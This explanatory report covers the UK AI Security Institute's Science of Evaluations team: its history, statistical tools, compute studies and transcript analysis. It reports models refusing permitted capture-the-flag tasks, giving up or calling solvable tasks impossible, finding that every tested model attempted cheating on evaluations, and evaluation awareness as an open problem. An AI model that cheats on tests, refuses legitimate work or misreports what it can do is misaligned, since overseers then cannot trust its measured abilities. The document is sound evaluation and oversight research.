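# The Science of Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute: its origins, remit and place in the institute

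## Where did the Science of Evaluations team come from?

The Science of Evaluations team is a research group within the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Most of AISI's testing teams each work on one kind of danger, such as cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The Science of Evaluations team instead studies whether test results are accurate, how uncertain they are, and whether they help to predict what later models will be able to do. AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the team first appears in public documents about a year later. AISI has published no account of the team's founding, so the evidence for its origins comes from progress reports, job adverts and web pages.

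### Evaluations, and why a government runs them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. The paper defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties" and adds that they are not pass/fail tests. The main subjects are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. DSIT conceded that people dispute the term, and also included narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

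The tests differ a good deal in cost and depth. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four techniques in a paper on its approach. The cheapest is a bank of questions with automatic scoring. AISI's researchers used 101 microbiology questions to compare language models from 2021 to 2023, and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Another technique is red-teaming, in which domain experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. A third, the human uplift study, tests whether people do better at a harmful task with AI than with existing tools such as web search.

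The last technique deals with agents, which are models given tools and allowed to take many steps towards a goal. In AISI's example, researchers at METR, a group that tests AI agents, told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no other input. The agent planned a phishing attack. In one run, it researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

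A failure like that is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or left out a tool it needed. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, better tools or extra training. DSIT's founding paper already used the term "evaluation-capability gap" for cases where inadequate elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate a system.

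AI companies run their own evaluations, so the government had to explain why it should run them too. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that became AISI, argued that a neutral third party must develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". DSIT added that developers' safety research followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. These are arguments for independent testing, which a university or charity could in principle provide. The argument for a state tester in particular is that judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires sensitive knowledge that governments do not share. DSIT held that only governments could run such tests.

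The new institute had little formal power, however. DSIT wrote that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its influence therefore depended mostly on whether companies and ministers believed its results, which gave it a practical reason to care about method from the start.

### From one researcher to an institute

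The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced the Taskforce in April 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to reflect its focus on risks from the most capable systems. By the end of October, the research team had tripled its capacity and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to the second progress report, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

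In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute with the research team at its core. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as policy functions. AISI therefore began almost entirely as a testing and research body.

At the summit, nine leading AI companies also agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. AISI had begun testing models before release, known as pre-deployment testing, by February 2024. That month the third progress report, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), put the technical staff at 23 researchers, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 in May.

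AISI began as part of DSIT. Its page on the government's website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, but gives no date or reason for the move.

### The first teams followed risks

AISI organised its early work and recruitment around potential harms from AI. DSIT's founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: capabilities with both legitimate and malicious uses, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and their safeguards, and loss of human control. A January 2024 list of vacancies, reposted as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, included posts for people to build and lead teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards, but no equivalent post for methodology.

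In February 2024 AISI listed the same testing areas twice within a week, in Hogarth's report and in the paper on its approach. Misuse came first, with separate workstreams on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber offence. Societal impacts covered the effects of AI on individuals and society. Work on autonomous systems examined whether models could copy themselves online, deceive people or build more capable models. Work on safeguards examined how well a model's protections withstood attack. Neither document names a team for the science of testing.

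A general job advert that the AI Safety Institute (2024) published on 24 June doesn't mention a Science of Evaluations team either, although it describes the organisation team by team. It lists "five workstreams" (chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, safeguards, societal impacts and autonomous systems). A separate platform team maintained shared infrastructure and wrote tools such as Inspect, AISI's open-source software framework for writing and running evaluations. So by mid-2024 AISI had one team that served all the others, but its work was engineering.

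AISI aimed to test rigorously from the start, but only later did it have a group of people whose main job was to pursue that aim. The founding paper of November 2023 has a heading called "Improving the science of evaluations". Under it, DSIT proposed research on future evaluations and on what claims an evaluation can support, alongside the rush to put existing tests into use. The heading is close to the team's later name, but DSIT gave the research as one of three examples of projects the institute "may pursue", and assigned no staff, leader or budget to it. In February 2024, AISI called safety testing "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice".

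### Dating the team

The first hint of a change came in July 2024, when Cozmin Ududec, who now leads the team according to MATS's *Cozmin Ududec (Coz)*, gave a talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the talk's abstract, *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute*, Ududec (2024) wrote that AISI's researchers had first built evaluations for societal impacts, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and agents, and were now broadening their work, for instance to study "how we could predict specific capabilities". Prediction later became one of the team's concerns, but the abstract does not mention a team.

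Three months later, on 24 October 2024, AISI published a blog post called *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It covers the practice of testing, from the choice of models to information security, and much of it concerns questions of method that AISI had not yet answered.

One problem was elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach. They also warned that testers overestimate a model's ability if they tune it on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI kept the two sets of tasks apart. Comparing models raised a related problem, because testers have limited time to adapt their prompts and tools to each one. If one model gets a week of this work and another gets a day, part of the difference in their scores comes from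 the unequal effort.

Another question affected the whole design of AISI's testing, which it was piloting in tiers:

- Tier 1 consisted of automated tests, which took a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Tier 2 added elicitation by hand and some expert red-teaming, and took one to two weeks.
- Tier 3 meant full red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, and could take several weeks.

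A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggered the next. This saves effort only if the simpler early tests are good stand-ins for the more demanding later ones. If an automated test misses a dangerous ability, nobody looks further. AISI called the reliability of these proxies "a key open scientific question".

AISI used autograders, which are language models that mark another model's answers, and gave them rubrics written by experts. It calibrated the autograders against human markers, but still listed their reliability, possible biases and closeness to expert judgement as things to check. For agents, AISI had not decided whether to write narrow, well-defined tasks or larger, more realistic ones.

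The post also argued that evaluations should be predictive. If every current model fails a test, the results don't show how close the next model is to passing. AISI suggested awarding partial credit or breaking hard tasks into stages, so that progress can be measured before a model completes the whole task.

One item on the list was a practice AISI had already adopted. Because access to an unreleased model is short, its staff wrote and approved the methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before the model arrived. They compared this to preregistration, the custom in other sciences of committing to an analysis before collecting data.

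Hardly any of these problems belong to a single risk area. For example, a biologist and a cyber specialist both need to know whether an autograder is reliable. That is a good argument for a team that works across the other teams' areas, although AISI did not draw this conclusion in the post.

The name appeared within weeks, in *Our First Year*, published on 13 November 2024 by Oliver Ilott, AISI's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. It mentioned a recent open call for outside collaborators on "key research areas like safeguards, science of evaluations, and safety cases", the last being structured arguments that a system is safe. This described science of evaluations as a research area, not a team, but the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement* page, online by December 2024, invites researchers to join what appears to be the same call and refers to the three areas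 as "workstreams". The science of evaluations workstream included research on agents and on elicitation, though by May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed elicitation as a separate strand.

AISI's June advert had used "workstream" for units with their own leads and staff, so the academic page's use of the word is the first reasonably firm public evidence of a team. A weaker sign from the same month is "Long-Form Tasks", a post dated 3 December 2024 about a method for evaluating AI as a scientific assistant. It is the earliest post on the institute's *Science of Evaluations* page, though AISI may have put it under that heading later.

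The team probably formed between late June and December 2024. These dates are inferred, and the earlier one is less certain because a general job advert could have left out a group of two or three people. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026, includes announcements of partnerships, grants and senior appointments, but not of the team's founding. No known government document from 2023 mentions the team.

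### The change of name in 2025

The team had been visible for only a few months when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute, its parent body, would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office.

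Ministers presented this as continuity. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", Computer Weekly reported, and Hogarth said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security". But the government also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

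The documents support the critics on bias. DSIT had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's first evaluation priorities. In February 2024 AISI had published its own bias test, in which a language model gave careers advice to invented teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to one with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, and 13% of the time when the parents were less well off. Kyle and Hogarth were right about weapons and cyber-attacks, which had both been priorities from the beginning.

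The renaming made no visible difference to the Science of Evaluations team. Its later posts in 2025 covered statistical modelling in May, autograders and elicitation in July, and the analysis of agents' transcripts (the full logs of their attempts at a task) in October. Autograders and elicitation had been on the list of open questions before the name changed. Such statistical methods work in much the same way whether a test concerns bias or bioweapons, so the team's research need not have changed when AISI chose different risks to focus on. The team's publications would not show whether it was asked to examine different tests first.

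## What is the team asked to do?

The team's published remit is one entry in the research agenda that the AI Security Institute (AISI) released on 6 May 2025. The agenda separates research on particular dangers, such as cyber misuse, from "generalised" research on measurement, which applies to all of them. Science of Evaluations is listed under the generalised research.

The team's goal is to develop and apply measurements of frontier models that are "accurate, robust, and useful in decision making". According to the entry, models had improved in such large jumps that researchers had radically changed how they tested them within two years. AISI saw the usual faults of a young science: no agreement on methods or even on terms, immature tools and protocols, and "haphazard data analysis", including poor treatment of uncertainty. It wanted much firmer experimental evidence behind the field's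 claims.

AISI described three methods for the team's work. The team stress-tests the claims, analyses and experiments that AISI itself relies on, which makes it partly an internal auditor. It builds tools that help others analyse results and run their own experiments. It also runs experiments to test whether common practices in safety testing and forecasting are robust.

There were four objectives for future research:

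- tools for understanding how agents behave and for checking the quality of results, beyond the success rate
- predictions of what new models can do before anyone evaluates them
- an open-source statistics package for measuring uncertainty when data are scarce
- a statistical framework that connects a model's attributes, its specific skills and the features of the tasks

AISI gave no deadlines or measures of success. It called the objectives a sample and said it could not publish the full scope of its research because the work is sensitive, so the team may have worked on an objective without publishing anything about it. The agenda does not seem to have changed since. AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes no later agenda, and the web page still had the same entry in August 2026. But AISI described the agenda as a "snapshot in time", and the team's actual priorities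 may have changed.

The team's work on transcript analysis answers the first objective. Progress on the other three has been uneven, with most of it in statistics.

### Estimating ability from little data

The agenda gives scarce data as an example of the problems the team works on. A single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), so testers may be able to afford only a few attempts. AISI proposed a hierarchical Bayesian model, a type of statistical model that estimates many related quantities together so that data on some supplements sparse data on others.

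The agenda has no numbers, but an invented case shows the idea. Suppose that a model's results on related tasks suggest a 50% chance of success on a new one, and that this expectation has the weight of ten attempts. It then counts as five successes and five failures. The model tries the new task ten times and succeeds twice. The raw success rate is 20%, while the pooled estimate is

(5 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 7/20 = 35%.

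If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 16% and 57% (the 95% credible interval). Ten attempts leave a lot of doubt, even with the borrowed evidence. That evidence matters less as data accumulate. For example, 20 successes in 100 attempts would give a pooled estimate of 25/110, or 23%.

The weight of ten is an assumption here. A full hierarchical model estimates it from how much success rates vary between tasks. The more similar the related tasks' rates are, the more strongly they pull on the new estimate. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

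Pooling misleads when the new task is unlike the others. If it needs a skill that none of the others needs, the observed 20% may be about right and the pooled 35% too high. In safety testing, an estimate that is too low is probably worse. For example, if related tasks suggest a success rate of 10%, again with the weight of ten attempts, and the model succeeds in eight of ten attempts at something dangerous, the pooled estimate is 9/20, or 45%, compared with an observed rate of 80%.

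Testers can check for this by working out how surprising the result would be if the new task did belong with the others. In the first example, two or fewer successes would occur about 13% of the time, which is fairly low but proves nothing. No successes at all would occur about 1% of the time, which would be a good reason to analyse the task separately. Luettgau and colleagues also compare statistical models using WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. Testers could use it to compare a model that pools the tasks with one that does not. If the budget allows, the most direct check is to run the new task more times.

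### Tools for uncertainty

AISI released the first version of its statistics package, HiBayES, on 12 May 2025, six days after the agenda. The package fits generalised linear models, which predict an outcome from a sum of effects. For a pass/fail test, the sum might include effects for the AI model, the subject and the difficulty of the task. A link function then converts the sum into a probability of success. In the hierarchical version, related effects come from a shared distribution, which produces the pooling.

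The output is a range of plausible values instead of a single score. Luettgau and colleagues explained why this matters for decisions, using a hypothetical danger threshold of 25% correct answers. With only a single score, an official would have to treat a model at 24.9% as harmless and one at 25.1% as risky, which few people would find reasonable. With a range, the official can see how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

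They tried the package on three problems, using public benchmarks. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and scored about 47% and 84% respectively. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because there are many more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance as midway between the two subjects' scores. The researchers more or less conceded that averaging each subject first would also have corrected the imbalance, but argued that it would not give a reliable measure of uncertainty.

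In the second problem, a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, conventional tests and HiBayES both showed GPT-4o ahead on the same two benchmarks. HiBayES also showed more clearly how large each gap was, with a larger one in coding (roughly 50% against 37%) than in reading comprehension (81% against 77%). Pooling had little effect here because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of answers.

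The third was closer to the problem in the agenda. Four models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with about ten repeats per task and, for two of the models, several levels of reasoning effort. The models solved most tasks either every time or never, and a standard statistical model for pass/fail data fits that pattern badly. A version that gave each task its own success rate fitted better. AISI's accompanying post, *HiBayES*, reported that more reasoning effort helped some of the models.

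In the paper, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if the credible interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is doubtful, because having few data can make an interval wide, and a wide interval easily contains a narrow one. The rule could therefore lead researchers to conclude that two models are equal when they have too few data to tell. Two later papers from the team describe a better test, in which two models count as equivalent if the whole interval for the difference between them falls within a margin too small to matter.

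The 2025 paper also didn't directly test how well the estimates hold up as data become scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this by comparing hierarchical models with three other methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This supports the team's choice of method. The models are in the HiBayES package, but the conference listing names no authors, so it is unclear whether the paper is the team's own.

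In July 2025 the team applied the same statistics to autograders. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* gives the reason: autograders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and to prefer longer answers. Researchers usually check an autograder by measuring how often it agrees with people, but this does not explain the disagreements. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, proposed estimating the grader's habits and the tested model's ability in one analysis. In its simplest form,

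underlying score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the tested model.

The grader effect measures how strict each grader is. A term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether an autograder favours models related to it, and a term for length shows whether it gives longer answers higher scores.

In the paper's most useful example, human and machine graders mostly judged the answers alike, but the humans consistently gave higher marks. A standard measure of their agreement came out below zero, which looks like a serious failure, but agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. Testers can correct for a steady difference like that, but not for random marking. All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so it demonstrates a method and has no findings about any real autograder. The method also treats human scores as a kind of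 ground truth, so it would miss an error that all the experts share.

The newest tool reduces the cost of testing. Evaluators normally fix the number of attempts at each question in advance, even though some estimates settle sooner than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced optstop, a program that monitors the credible interval during a test and stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough (five percentage points wide, with the paper's settings). It also stops when the interval is still wide but has almost stopped shrinking. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts is different from one that never does, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is and collects more data.

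Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring at low, medium and high performance. Each test ran to its full planned length of about 2,000 attempts (200 questions, ten times each), while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97% and moved the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Pooling the nine settings, Pilditch found an average shift close to zero, well inside a margin of two points either way, though three of the settings were inconclusive on their own.

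These savings probably overstate what AISI would gain in its most expensive tests. The experiment used ordinary benchmarks with ten repeats per question, and Pilditch notes that leaner designs leave less to cut. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so the safeguard for rare successes had to be tested in a separate analysis. Optstop also guarantees that an interval is narrow, but not that it contains the true value. In simulations of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that pooling can distort estimates near 0% or 100%, and advises evaluators to split unlike questions into separate groups, each of which then needs more data.

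AISI's website lists Pilditch's paper under Science of Evaluations, which confirms that it belongs to the team. In *Optimal stopping*, the post that announced optstop, AISI said only that it had been "exploring" uses for the tool in its own work, so its testers may not use it routinely.

### Predicting what models can do

For prediction, the agenda proposed combining a new model's attributes with past evaluation results. It singled out the effect of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. They cap it to save money, so a model may fail a task only because it ran out of tokens.

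The team published its main study of this, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. AISI's July post, *More compute, more capability*, links to the paper and credits the study to "Our Science of Evaluation team". The researchers let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use much more compute than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task and could keep submitting new answers in all of them, but it was told whether each answer was correct in only five. The researchers also included earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

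| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software engineering | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
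| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Compute still matters in software engineering, where the gains were small because the usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens, raising it to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a real exception, as every model levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

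McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously, counting a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a model can achieve than of what an ordinary user would get.

The cyber results matter most for prediction. AISI tracks cyber progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months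 used the lower budget, so forecasts based on it are likely to underestimate the pace of progress.

The study also gives testers a way to choose a token budget. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. If the trend continued, a week of work would take billions. However, the data include only tasks that some agent solved, and individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

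All this work measures models that already exist. The agenda aimed to predict a model's abilities before testing it, and no known publication from the team does that. AISI said in July that it was developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from runs with lower budgets. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each task to show how the chance of success rises with the number of tokens. They could tell one generation of models from the next with just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation needs five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task.

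This would make testing much cheaper, but it still requires access to the new model. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that the tasks a new model solves for the first time, which matter most in safety testing, are hard to predict. AISI reported a further difficulty, which is that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The conference paper isn't attributed to a team, but it is probably this team's work, because AISI's July post promised a paper on the same subject and Ududec, who leads the team, is a co-author.

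### Linking models, skills and tasks

AISI's last and most ambitious objective was a framework that would represent a model's architecture and training data, its specific skills, and the content and difficulty of each task. Only parts of this framework exist. If it worked, testers could explain why a model passes one task and fails another, and estimate how it would do on tasks nobody has tested it on.

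HiBayES can already include task difficulty and reasoning effort as effects. McFadyen and colleagues went a little further by analysing how a model's generation and a task's difficulty combine. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on three the improvement was clearly concentrated in the harder tasks. "Generation" here means only the order in which a company released its models. None of the published work uses architecture or training data, which companies rarely disclose for their leading models, and none estimates separate skills.

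In May 2025 AISI suggested two extensions of the HiBayES framework. One would estimate how performance on related tasks and subjects is correlated, and the other would use automated tests to predict the results of human uplift studies. The team has not published either.

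## How does it work with the teams that test models?

Most of AISI's tests come from groups that each cover one area of risk. Its May 2025 agenda listed six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone do harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. By then, the cyber group had built more than 80 automated evaluations, and the autonomous systems group had 50 tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Two general teams, Science of Evaluations and Capabilities Post-Training, serve all six areas. Capabilities Post-Training tries to get the best possible performance out of the models AISI tests.

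The specialists often depend on methods that the Science of Evaluations team studies. For example, the criminal misuse group used a language model to sort answers to criminal requests into "substantial", "unsubstantial" and "refusal", so the accuracy of its results depended on that autograder. But the specialists also work on methods themselves. The cyber group planned to study how agents move through tasks, classify the ways they fail and compare their results with those of human experts. AISI did not explain how the group would share this work with Science of Evaluations. The Red Team also works on the validity of tests. In July 2026 it published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported that every model tested for cheating had attempted it.

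### The boundary with elicitation

Elicitation was part of the science of evaluations workstream in late 2024, but by May 2025 it belonged to Capabilities Post-Training, the other general team. That team builds general-purpose agents, writes specialised tools for them and fine-tunes models (gives them extra training). AISI reported that the team's agent had the best known result on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks.

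But in July 2025 AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* credited the Science of Evaluations team with standardising elicitation experiments "across our workstreams" over the previous two months. Most likely, Post-Training develops the techniques and Science of Evaluations sets the rules for testing whether they work.

Suppose a new prompt appears to raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 40%. Under the protocol, researchers should have chosen a suitable baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and checked that no test material had leaked into the data used to develop the agent. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

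This explanation doesn't cover the whole protocol, which also gives advice on writing prompts, choosing tools and building the software around an agent. Post-Training ordinarily does all of these things. AISI described the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and set up a working group to coordinate them, but didn't say which teams belonged to it. The two teams' work probably still overlaps.

Getting these experiments right matters because, according to research that AISI cited, elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times the compute would.

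### From a test result to a report

According to an August 2025 job advert, the team stress-tests the claims in AISI's reports to developers, advises the testing teams and carries out longer research projects, such as its work on statistics and test-time compute. The advert's examples of things to examine include performance at different context lengths (the amount of text a model has to work with, which grows as an agent's attempt goes on), soft refusals (where a model stops trying without openly refusing) and surprising scores.

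AISI has not published a step-by-step account of how a result becomes a report, but an invented example shows where the team's checks could come in. Suppose the cyber group gives an unreleased model 50 tasks and the model solves 20. The group then drafts a report telling the developer that the model can solve 40% of the tasks and lacks the skills for the rest.

The team could have advised on the number of attempts, the token budget or the autograder before the test began, when the design could still change. After the test, an analyst could compare short attempts with long ones. If the model does much worse as its context grows, it may be losing track of its earlier work, and a better way of storing notes might raise its score. The analyst would need to be careful, because harder tasks also tend to take longer.

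Next, the analyst might find that the model gave up early on 10 of the 30 tasks it failed and asked the user for help. Those 10 failures would not show that the model lacked the skills for the tasks, because it had hardly tried them. Leaving them out would give 20 successes in 40 tasks, or 50%, but that figure could also be misleading, since the model may have abandoned the hardest tasks.

A surprisingly high or low score can point to an error. An agent that finishes a hard task in a few steps may have found a shortcut that the testers overlooked, and one that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones may have had a broken tool. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to read the transcripts in both cases. The last check would be that the report's wording claims no more than the evidence supports. AISI has not said whether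 the team can hold back a report or insist on a change.

### The case study of 6,390 transcripts

The fullest public example of such a check dates from October 2025, but the practice had begun by July. In a conference talk that month, *Beyond Pass/Fail*, Ududec described how AISI searches transcripts for flaws in its tasks that could make it misjudge a model's abilities.

For the case study, the team examined results from AISI's private set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a computer system or working out how a program functions. Nine models each made ten attempts at every task, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Two developers, which AISI called A and B, had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest, A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

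Every agent worked in a loop. The model wrote a message, usually with a tool call, and then responded to the output that the software returned. If a message contained no tool call, the software prompted the model to continue. The agents had five tools: a command line, Python, two programs for analysing compiled software, and a tool for submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, ran out of context or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong flags.

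The pass rates looked reasonable. Newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

To find out what lay behind these figures, the researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts. Finally, they used keyword searches and a language model to look for particular kinds of statement. They found several problems:

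| Models | Problem | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | Refused to do the task | At least 30% of attempts |
| B5 | Refused at some point | 10% of transcripts |
| B5 | Triggered a usage policy warning | 31% of transcripts |
| B1, B2, B3 | Wrote messages without calling a tool | More than 25% of messages |
| B1, B2, B3 | Called the task unsolvable, or asked the user for information or action | 20–60% of messages, in ten unsolved tasks |
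| A3, A4 | Hardly used their reasoning mode, though it was set to "high" | Few reasoning tokens compared with output |

B4 had the most serious fault. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted the refusal as if it were a flag. The software marked it wrong and the loop continued, so B4 called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rates did not distinguish these attempts from ordinary failures.

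How much the refusals distorted B4's score depends on whether they were spread across all the tasks or concentrated on some. AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of refusal, the chance of ten refusals on the same task would be about six in a million. Nearly every task would have had several genuine attempts, and the score would have been only a little too low. But if the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, B4 might never have tried about 21 of the 71. There is some sign of this in a sample of one attempt at each of ten tasks that no model solved, where B4 barely used the command line or Python on seven. AISI said that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the fault, but did not rerun the tests.

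A1, B2 and B3 gave up less directly, writing longer and longer messages and calling fewer tools as an attempt went on. One of A1's farewell messages began "My dearest friend". It is unclear whether better instructions would have kept these models working.

The checks also caught different things. The language model found almost no refusals by B5 in the ten unsolved tasks, while the keyword search found them in 10% of its transcripts. Anyone relying only on the language model could have missed the problem. AISI therefore recommended using several methods, actively looking for evidence that a test has gone wrong, and publishing the results of these checks with the scores.

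The study had weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledged. The researchers had no fixed procedure for reading transcripts, and only spot-checked the labels produced by the language model, GPT-4.1. It read one message at a time and did not see the tested models' private reasoning. Cost was also a constraint. Scanning 90 failed attempts for all the statements on the list cost about £300. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £21,000, although successful attempts were shorter and therefore cheaper to scan.

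AISI's summary for general readers, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, also differs from the full study. It attributes the 10% refusal rate to one agent and the policy warnings to another, but in the full study both belong to B5. The summary leaves out B4's refusals, the worst fault the team found.

### Tools for reading transcripts

In 2026 the team helped turn this kind of investigation into a standard procedure. Dubois and Zorer wrote it with co-authors from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), METR, the RAND Corporation, two universities and Meridian Labs, which develops evaluation software. The procedure has seven steps. Researchers choose a question, organise the transcripts in a database and read some of them. They then narrow the question to signs that software can detect, build a scanner to find those signs, check the scanner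 against known answers and use the results.

Dubois and colleagues give the example of a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. They replaced the search with a language model that read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task. Reading the whole transcript matters because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

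The scanner scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a scanner finds every refusal and raises no false alarms. It chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. This is a clear advance on the spot checks of 2025, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a researcher on the project supplied the correct answers. It is unclear which model did the scanning, because the paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 when it gives the result. After seeing the results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that wrongly declare a task impossible. They then tested the scanner again on the same transcripts, although a fair test of the new version would need fresh ones.

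Subtler behaviour will be harder to detect. Dubois and colleagues list evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as an open problem. They also don't know how many labelled transcripts a proper check requires, or how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

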